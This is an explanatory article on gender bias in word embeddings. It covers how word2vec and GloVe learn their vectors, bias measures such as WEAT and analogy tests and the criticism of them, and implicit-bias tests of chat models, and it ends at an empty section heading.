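# Gender bias in word embeddings and which protected attributes models should not encode

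## What is a word embedding, and what does it mean for one to carry gender bias?

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary one vector, a list of usually 50 to 1,000 numbers. A program learns these numbers from a large body of text by tracking which words appear near each other. Words with related meanings end up with similar vectors, so software that searches documents or sorts reviews can treat "sofa" and "couch" as similar even though they are spelled differently. The use of these embeddings in language processing grew quickly after 2013.

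Word embeddings also turned out to contain gender stereotypes. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) took the analogy in its title from a widely used embedding that Google had trained on news articles. Nobody had deliberately added that association. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether a stereotype in an embedding is itself a harm or only a risk of harm, and whether removing gender is possible or even wise. Much of that disagreement depends on where the embedding's numbers come from.

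### From counting neighbours to comparing words

In the 1950s the linguists Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth noticed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, an idea now called the distributional hypothesis. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a widely used textbook, illustrates it with the word "ongchoi". Someone who doesn't know the word but reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice will guess that it is a leafy green, because words like "spinach" and "chard" appear in similar contexts.

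The crudest way to turn this into numbers is to count how often each other word appears near a given word, say within four words on either side. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, "cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times, near "data" 8 times and near "computer" twice, which gives the vector (442, 8, 2). The vector for "digital" is (5, 1683, 1670), and the vector for "information" is (5, 3982, 3325).

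The usual way to compare two such vectors is cosine similarity. Multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results (the dot product), then divide by the two vectors' lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

For "cherry" and "information", the dot product is 442×5 + 8×3982 + 2×3325 = 40,716. The vectors' lengths are about 442 and 5,188, and dividing the dot product by the product of these lengths gives a cosine of about 0.018. The same calculation for "digital" and "information" gives 0.996. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Without the division, common words would look similar to almost everything because their count vectors are long.

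Count vectors work, but they have tens of thousands of entries, most of them zero. The methods word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) produce short vectors whose entries are almost all nonzero, and most research on gender bias in embeddings uses one or the other.

### word2vec: guess the neighbours

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced two versions of Google's word2vec. One predicts a word from its neighbours, and the other, skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word.

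Skip-gram training starts with random numbers. Every word gets two vectors, one for its role as the word in focus and one for its role as somebody else's neighbour. The program then moves through the text. Suppose it reaches "apricot" in the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam, a", with a window of two words on each side. "Jam" is a real neighbour. The program also draws a few words at random from the vocabulary, "aardvark" for instance, to serve as false neighbours. It computes the probability that a candidate c really belongs near the focus word w as

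σ(c · w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w))

so that a large dot product means "probably a neighbour". Then it adjusts the vectors to raise

log σ(c · w) + Σ log σ(−n · w)

where c is the real neighbour and the sum runs over the false ones, n. In practice each adjustment moves "apricot" a little towards "jam" and a little away from "aardvark". The size of the move depends on the error. If the program already gives "jam" a probability of 0.9, it scales the correction by 0.1; at a probability of 0.2, it scales it by 0.8. After billions of these steps the engineers discard the guessing apparatus and keep the vectors.

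Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) added the false neighbours as a shortcut in a second paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. The original formula compared each guess with every word in the vocabulary, often between a hundred thousand and ten million words. With a large body of text, the shortcut needs only two to five random words for each guess.

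Words with similar contexts get similar vectors because the text affects a word's vector only through which words occur near it and how often. If "nurse" and "midwife" had exactly the same neighbours in the same proportions, training would pull both vectors towards the same places and push both away from the same places, so the best position for one would be the best position for the other. The two words would never need to appear in the same sentence. Real words only approximate this, but *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) describes the vectors of words with similar contexts as converging.

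Bolukbasi and colleagues note that the phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", since people tend not to mention a gender they expect. Counting word pairs alone would therefore make nursing look like a masculine job. But the vector for "nurse" lies closer to "female" than to "male", because it reflects all the contexts in which the word appears.

### GloVe: fit the counts

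Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, started instead with the complete table of co-occurrence counts. They observed that ratios are more informative than raw frequencies. In a text collection of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam". The ratio was 0.085 for "gas", 1.36 for "water", which goes with both, and 0.96 for "fashion", which goes with neither.

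So they looked for vectors whose differences reproduce those ratios. If P(k|i) is the probability of finding word k near word i, and c_k is the neighbour vector of k, the requirement is

(w_i − w_j) · c_k ≈ log [ P(k|i) / P(k|j) ]

GloVe fits the dot product w_i · c_k, plus a correction term for each word, to the logarithm of the number of times i and k occur together. It minimises the squared error over all pairs that occur together at least once. Pairs with fewer than 100 co-occurrences get less weight because rare counts are noisy.

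The same calculation applies to "she" and "he" as to "ice" and "steam". The difference between the two pronouns' vectors, multiplied by the neighbour vector of "nurse" as a dot product, approximates the logarithm of how many times more likely "nurse" is to appear near "she" than near "he". The calculation separates words associated with women from words associated with men in the same way that it separates words associated with solids from words associated with gases, without distinguishing physical facts from social conventions.

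word2vec is closer to this than it looks. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that, if the vectors had unlimited room, skip-gram's ideal solution would set each dot product to a measure of how much more often two words meet than they would by chance (up to some weighting). Real vectors are short, so they hold a compressed version. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which version, for a close approximation of word2vec that they could solve exactly. Training picks up patterns one at a time, the strongest first, until the vectors have no capacity left. On Wikipedia the strongest patterns corresponded to recognisable topics. Karkada and colleagues also stress that the best-known trick of these vectors, that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", is no part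 of the training objective. It appears as a by-product, and so do the stereotypes.

### The gender direction

If "king" and "queen" differ in roughly the same way as "man" and "woman", that difference is worth isolating. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" largely cancels what the two pronouns share and leaves a vector that points in the direction in which they differ.

A toy example with invented numbers shows the steps. Let "she" be (0.6, 0.8) and "he" be (−0.6, 0.8). The difference is (1.2, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives the gender direction g = (1, 0). Suppose "nurse" is (0.28, 0.96). Its dot product with g is 0.28, a positive number, so "nurse" leans towards "she". The projection of the word onto the direction is

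w_g = (w · g) g = (0.28, 0)

and the remainder, (0, 0.96), is the part of "nurse" that has no component along g. Computing "he" minus "she" instead flips the sign and changes nothing else. In a real embedding the direction cuts across all 300 or so numbers at once, but the calculation is the same.

A single pair of words is an unreliable guide because words have other uses. "Man", for example, can also mean humanity or be a verb, as in "man the station". Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs, including she–he, mother–father and Mary–John, and extracted the line that accounts for most of the variation in their differences (the first principal component), clearly more than any other line. This line summarizes how words are used and doesn't define gender. In their embedding, even the word "male" falls on the female side of zero, though less far along than "female". They suspect this is because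 of phrases like "male nurse", but call that speculation.

### Supervised and unsupervised learning

In supervised learning, the training examples come with correct answers. A bank might take 10,000 old loans, each marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and train a program to predict the mark. Because the target is explicit, the bank can count the program's errors, both overall and separately for women and men.

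In unsupervised learning, a program learns from raw data without human labels, as word2vec does when trained on news articles. Mikolov and colleagues show that countries and their capitals line up in matching pairs in the vector space, although they gave the program no information about what a capital is.

Word2vec has a precise training objective, the formula given earlier, and it makes errors that can be counted, such as giving a real neighbour a low probability. Jurafsky and Martin call this self-supervision because the running text supplies the right answers. In the loan case, the model predicts something the bank cares about, which is whether borrowers repay. Nobody needs to know whether "jam" is likely to occur near "apricot". Word2vec is trained to predict this only as a way to get the vectors, and Jurafsky and Martin write, "We don't actually care about this prediction task".

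### Three things people mean by "bias"

Arguments about biased embeddings go wrong easily because the word has at least three meanings in this literature.

"Bias" has three senses here. The first is prior information, meaning the expectations any learner needs to generalize from past examples to new cases. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) start from this sense in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. It is standard in machine learning and implies no criticism. The second sense is a statistical association with gender. For example, the vector for "nurse" is closer to the vector for "she" than to the one for "he". This association can be measured, but the measurement does not show whether it is bad. The third sense is an association that people judge harmful, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reserve the word "prejudice" for it.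 They argue that prejudice differs from other bias only in its consequences, so no algorithm could identify it unaided.

Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post in which Narayanan presented the draft, gives examples. Text links flowers with pleasantness, which is harmless. It links occupations with women roughly in line with the share of women who work in them, which is a fact about the labour market, though sometimes one that results from past injustice. It also links African-American names with unpleasant words. These categories can overlap. For example, the association between nursing and women is statistically accurate, but it becomes a prejudice when a hiring program uses it to mark down a man.

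A related distinction is between definitional associations, where gender is part of the word's meaning, as in "mother", and stereotypical ones, which come from social patterns, as in "nurse". Bolukbasi and colleagues base their whole approach on this distinction. In their view, "brother" can be closer to "man" than to "woman", but "nurse" should be equally close to both.

The gender direction does not separate words that are gendered by definition from words that are gendered by stereotype. The same researchers asked American crowdworkers for words of both kinds, such as "waitress" and "menswear" for definition and "sewing" and "football" for stereotype. They then guessed each word's gender by whether its vector was closer to "she" or to "he". The guesses matched the crowdworkers' answers for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. The researchers did find a different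 direction that separates gender-specific words from gender-neutral ones, so the embedding holds some trace of the distinction, but someone has to decide that the distinction matters before looking for it.

Some people doubt that there is a sharp line between a word's definition and the stereotypes attached to it. In the comments under Narayanan's post, the computer scientist Hal Daumé III objected that maleness may correlate with "doctor" but is hardly part of what the word means. Bryson replied that a term's meaning is the set of expectations people have for its use. On that view, a stereotype differs from a definition only in degree. For most words, Daumé's distinction can be tested by checking whether a sentence sounds odd, as "the waitress is a man" does and "the nurse is a man" does not. The test works less well for "beard", which Bolukbasi and colleagues count as arguably gender-specific.

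### From words to people

Sex is a protected attribute, which means that a law or policy forbids certain unequal treatment based on it, as with race or age. Protected attributes belong to people, so they become relevant to an embedding, which lists words, when a program uses it to turn a text about a person into numbers, for instance by averaging the vectors of all the words in a résumé. Ranking résumés is then a downstream task, or a later use of the embedding. By 2016 such uses ranged from web search to parsing CVs, and anyone could download Google's vectors and put them to a new use.

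A vector encodes an attribute if someone can predict the attribute from it better than by chance. For example, if a simple classifier can guess an applicant's sex from the average of a résumé's word vectors, that average encodes sex. The information does not have to lie along the gender direction and may be spread over many numbers that each seem unrelated to sex.

Deleting "she" and "he" from the résumé would not necessarily help, because other features can act as proxies, meaning that they reveal the protected attribute. A first name is an obvious proxy, and a sport is a less obvious one. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attribute much of that closeness to the female associations of both words. Listing softball on a résumé may therefore reveal the applicant's gender.

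### Where these embeddings stand in 2026

word2vec and GloVe are static: "mouse" has one vector, whether the sentence concerns rodents or computers. Language models, which compute a fresh vector for each word in its sentence, have largely replaced them. So have text-embedding models, which give a whole sentence or document one vector for use in search, retrieval and matching. Static embeddings survive as a research tool and as groundwork. The August 2026 release of Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) places its embeddings chapter in a volume called *Large Language Models*, ahead of the chapters on neural networks and transformers.

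The bottom layer of a large language model is a table of vectors for words and pieces of words, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics* likens to a word embedding. Newer systems also learn first from raw text, typically by predicting missing or upcoming words. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified model of next-word prediction and finds that concepts emerge from the statistics of the training text, much as Karkada and colleagues found for word2vec. Developers then train the newer models further on matched pairs of texts or on human feedback, so a bias score from a 2013 table of word vectors cannot be assumed to apply to a system in use today.

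## How is gender bias in embeddings measured, and how much has been found?

Most measures of gender bias in an embedding are based on whether a word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", lies closer to words for women or to words for men. The measures differ in which words they compare and how they turn the distances into a score. By changing these choices, researchers have made the same embedding look biased, unbiased, or biased in the opposite direction.

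Nearly all the early measures are intrinsic, meaning that researchers compute them from the vectors alone. These scores don't by themselves show whether a system that uses the embedding will make unfair decisions.

### Occupations and analogies in Google's news vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues kept 26,377 lower-case words and short phrases from the 50,000 most frequent entries in Google's news-trained word2vec embedding, then projected occupation words onto the line between "he" and "she". The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite and hairdresser, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher, captain and architect.

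To find out whether people share these associations, the researchers asked ten American crowdworkers per occupation whether it was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between the projections and the crowd's ratings was 0.51, a clear but loose match, where 1 would mean the same order of occupations and 0 would mean no relation. The projections also correlated at 0.81 with those from a GloVe embedding trained on web pages, so the pattern is not specific to word2vec or to news writing.

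Next they had a program generate analogies. It searched for pairs of words x and y whose difference points the same way as the difference between "she" and "he", and scored each pair as

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The limit on |x − y| keeps out pairs of unrelated words. Ten crowdworkers judged each of 150 pairs the program produced. At least five of the ten called 29 pairs stereotypical, such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon, and at least five called 72 pairs appropriate, such as queen–king and convent–monastery.

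The third measurement gives a single number for a whole set of words. If N is a set of words that ought to be neutral and g is the gender direction, then

DirectBias_c = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

where the sum runs over the words w in N. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 1 the score is the average size of the words' gender component, whichever way each word leans. At c = 0 every word with any gender component at all counts as 1, however small the component. For 327 occupations and c = 1, the score was 0.08.

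Bolukbasi and colleagues took this to confirm that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. For comparison, two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046, so the average occupation word's gender component is less than twice what chance alone would produce. This comparison is rough because real word vectors don't spread evenly in all directions. The average also hides the extremes, since "nurse" may have a large gender component while dozens of other occupations have almost none.

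They also measured how much of the similarity between two neutral words comes from gender. The calculation removes the gender component from both vectors, rescales them to length 1, and checks how far their similarity has fallen:

β(w, v) = [ w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (|w⊥| |v⊥|) ] / (w · v)

Here w⊥ is what remains of w after its gender component is removed. If two words have a similarity of 0.30 before the removal and 0.10 after it, β is 0.67, or 67%. β was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball", and 35% for "waitress" and "softball". It was −1% for "pitcher" and "softball", as expected, since those words are related for reasons other than gender.

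### The Word Embedding Association Test

The most widely used measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which is based on the Implicit Association Test from psychology. In the psychology test, people sort words into categories by pressing one of two keys, and they respond faster when two categories that share a key seem to them to belong together. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) replaced reaction time with cosine similarity to create WEAT in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, the published form of the 2016 draft by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues.

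WEAT needs four lists of words. Two are targets, such as male names (X) and female names (Y), and two are attributes, such as career words (A) and family words (B). Each target word w gets an association score, its average similarity to the first attribute list minus its average similarity to the second:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

The effect size is the gap between the two target lists, measured in standard deviations:

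d = [ mean of s over X − mean of s over Y ] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "John" scores 0.09, "Paul" 0.05, "Amy" −0.03 and "Joan" −0.07. The male names average 0.07 and the female names −0.05, a gap of 0.12. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.063, so the effect size d is about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. Dividing all four scores by ten would leave d unchanged. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the two lists separate, and it can be large even when the differences in similarity are tiny.

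Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, using word lists from earlier studies of people.

| Association tested | Effect size in the embedding | p-value | Effect size in people | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.81 | 0.001 | 0.72 | about 39,000 |
| Maths with male terms, arts with female terms | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.82 | about 28,000 |
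| Science with male terms, arts with female terms | 1.24 | 0.01 | 1.47 | 91 |

For comparison, the harmless association of flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones scored 1.50. The test reproduced every human association the researchers tried.

Caliskan and colleagues warn against directly comparing the columns for embeddings and people, because the "subjects" in their experiments are words, not people. The career figures therefore don't show that the embedding is two and a half times as biased as the public. In the human test, the p-value measures how likely a sample would be to give such a result if people in general had no such association. In WEAT, the program pools the target words and splits them again into two lists of equal size. With eight words on each side, there are 12,870 ways to do this, so a p-value of 0.018 means that about 230 of the splits give a larger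 gap than the original lists do.

A low p-value is therefore evidence that the difference between these maths words and these arts words is not due to chance in how the words were divided into two lists. It doesn't show how many of the people who wrote the web pages share the association, or that another collection of text or another choice of eight words would give the same result.

A second test by the same team compares the vectors with real-world statistics. For each occupation, it subtracts the word's average similarity to male terms from its average similarity to female terms, then divides by the standard deviation of all those similarities. Across 50 occupations, this score correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in the occupation who were women in 2015. For first names that both sexes use, the score correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with that name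 who were women in the 1990 census. The occupation result shows that the gender component of occupation words mostly reflects who does the jobs, rather than noise. It can't settle the moral question of whether an association is harmless because it matches the labour market.

### "Doctor" was not an allowed answer

Analogies made the subject famous, but they turned out to be the weakest part of the evidence. The usual way to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to X" is to compute "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman", the same arithmetic that leads from "king" to "queen". *Fair Is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2020) pointed out that the standard software also never returns a word that appears in the question, a rule the formula does not show. The program therefore could not have answered "doctor", whatever the vectors were.

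Nissim and colleagues removed the rule and reran the famous examples on Google's news vectors. They tried the usual addition method, a variant that multiplies similarities, and the pair-scoring formula of Bolukbasi and colleagues. The first two methods gave identical answers.

| Question | Addition or multiplication, usual rule | Addition or multiplication, rule removed | Bolukbasi's formula, original settings | Bolukbasi's formula, limits removed |
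|---|---|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor | midwife | gynecologist |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer | no answer | schoolteacher |

The blank occurs because Bolukbasi and colleagues had cut the vocabulary to the 50,000 most frequent entries, and "computer programmer" ranks 57,255th. They got the analogy in their title from the addition method instead.

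The embedding returns "doctor" once the rule against repeating a word from the question is removed, but this doesn't show that it is unbiased. Removing the rule also breaks analogies that have nothing to do with stereotypes. On a standard set of test questions, the accuracy of the addition method fell from 0.71 to 0.21, mostly because of answers like "man is to king as woman is to king". The difference between "man" and "woman" is often too small to move the result away from the starting word. The program returns both "king" and "doctor" for this reason, so neither answer is informative about gender.

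Some answers that look biased are also ambiguous. "Gynecologist" might reflect a belief about which doctors are women, or just the fact that gynecologists treat women. With the rule removed, "man is to doctor as dog is to" gives "veterinarian", which is plainly about patients.

Bolukbasi's formula avoids some of these problems because the researcher supplies only "she" and "he", not the occupation, but it still requires settings. In their 2019 preprint, Nissim and colleagues varied the vocabulary size and the limit on |x − y| for the "doctor" question. With 50,000 words, the answer went from "doctors" to "nurse" to "midwife" to "woman" as they raised the limit from 0.8 to 1.2. With 100,000 words, it was "gynecologist" throughout. There is no correct answer to tune these settings against. The formula also can't return the same word twice, since a word minus itself has no direction. The figure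 of 29 stereotypical pairs out of 150 is therefore a share of the pairs that differ by gender, and doesn't measure how often a neutral answer would have been the best one.

Researchers' expectations can also affect the results. A 2019 paper by Thomas Manzini and colleagues had "Black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police" in its title. Nissim and colleagues found, and Manzini's team confirmed, that the team had accidentally run the query the wrong way round, so the program had in fact linked "Caucasian" with "criminal" and "black" with "police". Manzini's team had still found what they were looking for by reading down the list of candidate answers. For one analogy in a later version of the paper, the reported word ranked, on average, at about position 7,172 in the list.

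Nissim and colleagues still hold that embeddings contain human biases. Their criticism applies to analogies but not to the occupation projections or WEAT, since neither involves picking a single word as the answer. Those two measures have other weaknesses.

### Seed words and word frequency

Every measure so far depends on a few "seed words" that stand for "male" and "female", and changing them can reverse the result. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) ran WEAT with a single word in each list. With "masculine" and "feminine" as seeds, "door" was more male than "curtain", with an effect size of 2.0. With "woman" and "man" as seeds, "door" was more female than "curtain", with the same effect size. The reported p-value was 0.0 both times.

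With only one target word on each side, the effect size d is always 2 or −2, however small the gap between the two words' association scores, because the standard deviation is exactly half that gap. WEAT is most fragile with lists this short. Caliskan and colleagues used at least eight words on each side in their gender tests and took the lists from published psychology research, which leaves much less room for this kind of manipulation. But longer lists don't remove the general problem, because nobody has an objective list of words for "male" or "family".

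WEAT can also register a bias that isn't in the text when its seed words differ in frequency. The length of a word2vec vector depends on how common the word is, and cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. Suppose a word has a dot product of 2 with each of two seed words, which means that the text associates it equally with both. If the word's vector has length 1 and the seed vectors have lengths 4 and 5, the cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, and WEAT registers a bias. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, a word that is neutral in the text gets a WEAT score of zero only if the two seed words are equally frequent.

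Differences in word frequency usually do little to distort gender tests, since "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" are about equally common, but they can distort tests that use lists of names. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) found that WEAT scores from different regions' text tracked racial hostility in those regions, but the relationship disappeared once the analysis controlled for how often names typical of the minority group appeared relative to those of the majority. The test had partly scored names as unpleasant because they were rare. The same could happen in a gender test that uses names, such as the career and family test, if the female names are rarer than the male ones.

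Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a measure without the division, the dot product of a word's vector with a gender direction of length 1. This let them estimate, from counts in the training text, what the value would be if the embedding reproduced the text perfectly. The difference between the actual value and this estimate is what the training method adds. They made this comparison for word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, with negative numbers for female and positive ones for male.

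The gender association of "nurse" went from −0.190 in the text to −1.047 in the embedding, and that of "housekeeper" from −0.132 to −0.927. Across 68 words from stereotyped analogies, the average size of the association rose from 0.253 to 0.450. For 164 words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen" and "dad", it rose from 0.231 to 0.522. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, it barely changed, from 0.125 to 0.119.

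This is probably because "nurse" shares many neighbouring words with female terms, and compressing each word into a few hundred numbers strengthens that kind of similarity. But not every stereotype grew. "Doctor" was slightly female in the Wikipedia text (−0.135) and closer to neutral in the embedding (−0.059). The figures for the text rest on two estimated constants, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

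### Six embeddings at a financial regulator

The most useful recent comparison is *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi, 2025), by staff at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms. They applied several of these measures to six free embeddings that firms might use. Three were static embeddings: GloVe, word2vec and one from the software package spaCy. The other three came from models that produce vectors on demand. These were BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, and SBERT, a text-embedding model built for comparing sentences.

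One study began with 95 analogies covering gender, ethnicity, age, disability, region and social class. The three static embeddings each gave between 17 and 24 biased answers, BERT gave 16, GPT-2 gave 5 and SBERT gave 4. GPT-2's low count is not good evidence of low bias, because 88 of its answers made no sense. SBERT did better, with only 4 nonsensical answers. Across all six embeddings, 15 of the biased answers concerned gender and 28 concerned disability.

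Dwyer and colleagues' measurements along a gender direction varied in the same way. In GloVe, "colonel" was the second most male word and "ballerina" the eighth most female, out of about 58,000. In GPT-2, the most male words included "quartered" and the most female included "excavator". Models like GPT-2 compute vectors for words in sentences, but the team fed them words one at a time, so the direction probably captured something other than gender. Even in the static embeddings, the gender direction accounted for less than 40% of the variation among the word pairs that defined it. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a higher share using ten pairs, while Dwyer and colleagues used about forty, including "governess" and "governor".

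Using the WEAT, Dwyer and colleagues report no significant link between men and work or between women and family in any of the six embeddings, unlike the original study by Caliskan and colleagues. They suggest that the results differ because they used words like "he" and "she", while the original study used first names.

The study's own table suggests another explanation. For word2vec, the effect size is −0.57 and the p-value is 0.996. Because the test was one-sided, a p-value that close to 1 indicates a strong association in the opposite direction from the one tested. That direction depends on whether men or women came first in the lists, and the study's main text and appendix disagree about the order. The disability test suggests that a negative score may mean the stereotype was present. The appendix includes the word "unhealthy" in its lists for both disability and ill health, so the two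 lists are almost certain to be associated. Yet word2vec scored −1.77 on this test, and the study counts the stereotype as absent.

Most likely, the appendix gives the true order and the team tested for the reverse of these stereotypes. If so, all three static embeddings link men with work and women with family, with effect sizes of about 0.5 to 0.6, well below the 1.81 that Caliskan and colleagues found with names. SBERT would then associate men with seniority (0.54) but show only a weak and uncertain link between gender and family (0.27).

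### Vectors that depend on the sentence

In newer models, a word's vector changes with the sentence around it, so context could in principle override a stereotype. For example, the vector for "plumber" in "She is a plumber" should lean female. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) tested whether it does in *Is She Even Relevant?*. They trained a Dutch version of BERT from scratch on 508 books, about 26 million words in total, and saved copies of the model during training.

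A simple classifier, trained at each stage to tell the vectors of female words from those of male words, began at about 50% accuracy, which is chance, and levelled off above 92%. The gender information was spread across the 768 numbers in each vector. The most informative number gave 77% accuracy on its own, but leaving it out barely changed the overall accuracy.

They then placed job titles in 5,148 short sentences of the form "The woman is a plumber" and checked which side of the classifier's boundary the job title's vector fell on. The vector fell on the side of the stated gender in 82.5% of sentences that matched the stereotype and 43.7% of those that went against it, which is worse than chance. For women in jobs that men mostly do, the rate was 9% if the job title had no feminine ending and 83% if it had one.

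Stereotype and grammar are both possible causes of the striking 9% figure. Dutch job titles without a feminine ending were historically masculine, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully separate grammar from social expectation. Their model is also very small by current standards, and one trained on far more text might take better account of the word "woman" in the sentence.

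Grammar complicates bias measurement even more in Spanish and French, where every noun has a gender. In Spanish, "moon" is feminine and "sun" is masculine, and the articles and adjectives around them must agree. Embeddings encode these patterns, and a bias measure designed for English would count them as stereotypes. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, tried to isolate grammatical gender so that it could be removed before measuring bias. They put almost 6,000 names of inanimate things in each language into short, bland sentences and ran these through BERT-type models. The simplest estimate of the grammatical direction, the average masculine vector minus the average feminine one, worked better than directions from trained classifiers. Until researchers routinely make a correction of this kind, bias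 scores for Spanish or French are not comparable with those for English.

### Chat models that pass the explicit tests

Companies often keep the internal vectors of their chat models private, so outsiders can't calculate a WEAT score and can only study how the models respond to prompts. The models do well on tests that raise stereotypes openly. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports that, when given ambiguous questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly said 98% of the time that there was not enough information to answer. It also treated groups almost identically in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

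Bai and colleagues then adapted the Implicit Association Test into a prompt. The prompt contains two labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and a shuffled list of words from two groups, with words such as "wedding" and "office". It asks the model to write one of the labels after each word and doesn't mention bias. The score is the sum of the shares of stereotypical pairings in the two groups, minus 1. A score of 0 means no pattern, 1 means every pairing is stereotypical, and −1 means every pairing reverses the stereotype.

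In one typical reply, GPT-4 sorted fourteen school subjects between "girl" and "boy". It gave "girl" to all of the seven humanities and arts subjects except philosophy and history, and "boy" to five of the seven sciences, including physics, engineering and maths but not biology or chemistry. The score for that reply is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

The full study tested eight models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, using more than 33,000 prompts. On average the models showed 19 of the 21. All eight linked boys with science, and they also tended to pair women with home and with words for powerlessness. These gender effects were moderate, and those for race were larger. The bigger models generally showed more bias than the smallest ones.

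In a forced-choice test, someone who has to divide "wedding" and "office" between Julia and Ben, knowing nothing else about them, has little to go on except the stereotype, and might follow it without believing that Julia cares less about her job. Similarly, the test shows that the association is available to a model and that safety training has not removed it, but it doesn't show that the model would use the association when it has better information. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a separate set of decision tasks.

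Even so, prompts may be the best available way to measure bias in chat models. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) argues that they are more promising than scores from internal vectors, because they resemble how psychologists assess people and rely on what the model writes.

The models that Bai and colleagues tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, date from 2024 or earlier and answered immediately. Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the word association test with this reasoning switched on and off, using the stereotypes that appeared consistently in the original study. As its title indicates, reasoning reduced the bias selectively. A score from 2024 is therefore a poor guide to a current model, and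 anyone reporting a new score needs to state whether the model was reasoning during the test.

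## Why might bias matter more in a system that has no set task?

A bias score for an embedding has no correct value to compare it with. Caliskan and colleagues could show that male names lean strongly towards career words, but nobody can say what a faultless embedding would have scored. A bank that predicts loan repayments is better placed, because it eventually learns which borrowers repaid. This difference is the starting point for an argument that bias is more worrying in an embedding than in a system built for one task:

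1. A system built by supervised learning for a set task makes predictions about individuals, and its training data include the correct outcome for each of them.
2. An auditor can therefore compare the system's errors for women and men, and can test whether using gender makes its predictions more accurate.
3. A word embedding has no individuals and no recorded outcomes. Its training objective concerns only which words occur near each other, so nothing in training separates a useful gender association from a harmful one.
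4. People reuse embeddings in tasks that the makers did not foresee, so the makers can't make up for this by testing the right task in advance.
5. Bias in an embedding is therefore harder to detect and correct than the same bias in a system with a set task, and so it is more worrying.

Several papers supply parts of this argument, but none reaches the conclusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that an embedding has "no clear individuals" and no classification task defined in advance. This was why they could not simply borrow existing methods for fair classification. They add that similar issues arise in both settings, but they don't say that bias matters more in an embedding.

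Caliskan-Islam and colleagues come closer. They contrast their subject with the explicit decision tasks of earlier fairness research and call the concerns they raise "possibly harder to address". But they are comparing those concerns with intentional discrimination, not with a biased loan program. In the milder published version, Caliskan and colleagues end by urging caution when engineers build the products of unsupervised learning into decision-making systems.

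Researchers working with other kinds of data have made similar points. Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Convex Formulations for Fair Principal Component Analysis*, study a method that compresses many columns of data into a few. They note that fairness is easier to define in supervised learning because a positive prediction often corresponds to a positive decision, such as giving a loan to an applicant who is predicted to repay it. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, observe that most fairness criteria rely on outcome labels and that there is little research on auditing a system without them.

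To conclude that a bias is more worrying because it is harder to check, one must also assume that a hidden bias is worse than a visible one of the same size. That assumption is reasonable for someone deciding whether to release an embedding to strangers, but it doesn't follow that the biases in embeddings are larger or do more damage.

### What labels make it possible to check

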